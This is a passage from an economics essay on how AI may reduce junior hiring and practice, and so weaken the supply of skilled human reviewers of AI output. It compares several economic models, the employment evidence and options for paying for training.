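Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model training as a bargain between a senior and a junior. The junior can't pay in cash or make a binding promise to pay later, so they do menial work in exchange. AI can do that work for almost nothing, which leaves the junior with less to offer. But AI can also make fully trained people more productive, which increases the gain from training someone.

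Which effect is stronger depends on how much a fully trained person produces compared with a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the ratio of their output is above *e*, about 2.72, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if the novice's work is worth $50 an hour, the trained person's would have to be worth at least $136. Below that ratio, seniors have less knowledge to sell and training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end training. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) gives the example of a law firm whose juniors start on harder work and finish their training sooner, which leaves the partners less time to profit from them.

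In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025), each junior works beside an expert and becomes as skilled as that expert by picking up knowledge that nobody can write down. The best experts have more applicants than places. When AI takes over some of the routine work, these experts need fewer juniors, so some juniors go to less skilled experts instead. Output rises immediately, but growth can slow even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, because part of the next generation has learned from less skilled experts. Juniors would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings. The effect reverses if AI saves experts so much time that they can take on more juniors in total.

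Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the falling cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person check the result. In their model, people gain the experience needed for checking like this:

change in experience = δ × education^γ × (work + σ × simulation)^(1−γ) − d × experience

Here δ is the speed of learning, γ is the importance of theory relative to practice, σ is how realistic the simulation is (from 0 to 1), and d is how fast experience fades. Education and practice are multiplied together, so no amount of study can make up for having no practice. If the two matter equally (γ = ½), cutting practice by three quarters halves the experience people gain. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of practice at entry-level work the "Missing Junior Loop". They add that experts who correct an AI's mistakes produce the data that trains it to replace them.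 Firms release unchecked work when checking would cost more than the losses they expect to bear themselves.

The most pessimistic model is in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. People making decisions need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case in front of them. Studying a case gives them some of both, and the general knowledge also helps everyone else. For example, a programmer who traces a rare bug fixes their own system and may also post an explanation that thousands of others can use. If an AI gives good advice about each case, people lose most of their personal reason to study it. They then contribute less general knowledge, and the existing shared knowledge goes out of date.

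In this model, general knowledge can disappear entirely, making even excellent advice about a particular case useless. This collapse requires accurate AI and people who readily cut their effort. The total cost of effort is proportional to effort raised to the power α, and a collapse can sustain itself only if α is below 1.25. At that threshold, doubling someone's effort raises the cost of a little more effort by about 19%. If that cost rises faster, people keep making some effort, and knowledge shrinks without vanishing.

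*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this response, and that it is increasingly hard to defend the basic model's assumption that AI creates no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider an AI that adds its own knowledge. In that version, some knowledge survives a collapse, but the rest of the argument holds unless the AI can fully replace what people contribute.

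The models differ on what juniors lose, which affects how to help them. Catalini and colleagues think juniors lose practice, which a good simulator could replace. In Ide's model, they lose time with the best experts, so a simulator would help only if it could teach what those experts can't explain. The models also differ on whether better AI helps people. Garicano and Rayo's trainees can benefit if it makes trained people productive enough, and Ide's can benefit if experts take on more trainees. Acemoglu and colleagues find that once AI reaches a certain accuracy, improving it further makes people worse off.

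All four models assume that people gain expertise or shared knowledge through their own work and study. They show what would follow if the second premise of the review paradox were true, but they are not evidence for it.

### Fewer juniors, and a dispute about why

A shortage of reviewers would take years to appear. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) models what happens when firms hire fewer juniors. The number of senior evaluators doesn't change until the missing juniors would have become senior. If 3.3% of seniors then leave each year, it takes another 21 years for half of the eventual decline to occur. Junior hiring is therefore one of the few early signs of a shortage.

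Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from letting more of them go.

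Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Young people's employment growth differs by about 18 percentage points between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees halves this difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. But AI can do much of the work that graduates do, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect. Employment in the exposed occupations had also followed a different trend before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.

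Iscenko and Millet (2026) think blaming AI is a mistake. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports their finding that junior and senior job advertisements in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Rising interest rates are one rival explanation. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that interest rates affect overall employment but poorly explain why young people lost out most. The gap has also kept growing long after rates peaked.

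Remote work is another possible cause, because AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) describes a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the link between AI and junior hiring weakened after they accounted for remote work. In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work alone reduces the 18-point difference only to 15 points.

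Gan finds that white-collar occupations that involve more producing and less judging have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no clear break after 2022. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a skills mismatch. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent US graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. This and the payroll findings can both be true, because a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed, but isn't learning to review software either.

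Rost and Stephany surveyed 1,435 German firms, which expected AI to reduce their hiring of both junior and experienced staff over the next two years, but of juniors more. In an experiment within the survey, managers were less willing to use AI instead of a new junior when the work needed judgement and knowledge of the context, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Firms may therefore keep some of the junior jobs that teach the most, though what managers say in a survey may not match whom they hire.

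AI is probably responsible for some of the fall in junior hiring, but nobody knows how much. If interest rates or the economy are the main cause, hiring could recover. Whatever the cause, people who don't get these jobs miss the practice that comes with them. Job counts also don't measure what juniors do at work. A firm could hire as many juniors as before but have them approve AI-written code from their first day.

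Fewer students are choosing the field as well. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data that Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). The total includes students partway through their degrees, so the number of new students has probably fallen faster. Computing was one of the fastest-growing fields until recently, so part of the drop may be the end of a boom. Press reports link the drop to AI and the loss of entry-level jobs, but the enrolment figures don't show why students chose something else.

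### Will anyone need the skill by then?

A student who starts a computing degree in 2026 might become a senior reviewer in the late 2030s. By then AI may produce so few faults, or catch so many of its own, that firms hardly need human reviewers. Years of training in finding faults would then be partly wasted, and the fall in enrolment would be a sensible response. AI reviewers have improved fast enough that firms should take this possibility seriously.

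AI could also speed up training. Catalini and colleagues expect it to create realistic simulations suited to each learner. A trainee reviewer could see more serious faults in a month than most engineers see in several years, and find out straight away which ones they had missed, which rarely happens at work. The experiments with AI tutors are mildly encouraging, since the tutor that gave Turkish pupils hints did no measurable harm. But nobody has trained professional reviewers this way and tested them against colleagues who learned on the job.

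If firms keep training people and the skill turns out to be unnecessary, they lose the money they spent on training. If they stop and the skill turns out to be needed, they won't be able to hire experienced reviewers, because nobody will have trained any, and new ones would take years to develop. This is a reason to keep training some people, though not necessarily as many as before. It is strongest for work where a missed error could be disastrous, such as payment systems and medical software.

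### Who could pay

Employers have the clearest reason to pay when they bear most of the harm from errors that reviewers miss and keep their staff for years. This is more true of a bank that reviews its own payment software than of a small agency that builds websites for other firms. Trainees could share the cost by working for lower pay for a time after training, as Kellogg Insight suggests. This would solve the problem of trainees having no money upfront, but it would tie them to one employer.

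Professional bodies can deal with poaching by making training a condition of practising. If every employer has to train people, none can save money by hiring only people others have trained. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), mandatory training also keeps AI from eliminating shared knowledge in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, though AI still erodes it. Medicine and law already have such rules, but most programmers need no licence. Software firms could instead pay into a shared training fund, which Garicano also suggests. However, established members of a profession can use licensing to keep newcomers out.

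Insurers could make the danger of rare disasters visible to firms. In the illustration, an insurer covering the full $100 million would expect to pay out $500,000 a year for a firm with unpractised reviewers and $200,000 for one with practised reviewers. It could offer the second firm a discount of up to $300,000, which is more than the practice costs. An insurer with a thousand such customers would also see about ten of these faults a year, so it could learn over time which firms' reviewers catch them. Catalini and colleagues expect insuring the results of AI work to become a major business. But a firm worth $20 million has little reason to buy $100 million of cover. Insurance would work this way only if the law made firms liable for the harm and required them to insure against it.

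Governments can pay for training directly. Garicano points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement. Public money makes most sense for general skills that many employers will use, because no single employer can collect the full benefit. Universities could also teach students enough to be more useful than the AI when they start work, though that moves much of the cost to students and taxpayers.

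Acemoglu and colleagues suggest the more drastic step of temporarily halting AI that gives people individual advice, then permanently limiting its accuracy. For reviewed work, this would probably be an expensive way to preserve skill. In the illustration, practice and escaped errors cost a firm $700,000 a year if its AI gets 5% of items wrong, even with well-practised reviewers. With the better AI and no practice, the firm loses $125,000 a year.

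Regulators would do better to set a test for reviewers of high-risk work than to require them to practise, as pilots must. Reviewers would have to find a minimum share of planted faults without raising too many false alarms, and employers could choose the cheapest way to get them to that standard. A rule requiring a certain number of hours of coding by hand would make firms pay for practice whose effect on review nobody has measured.
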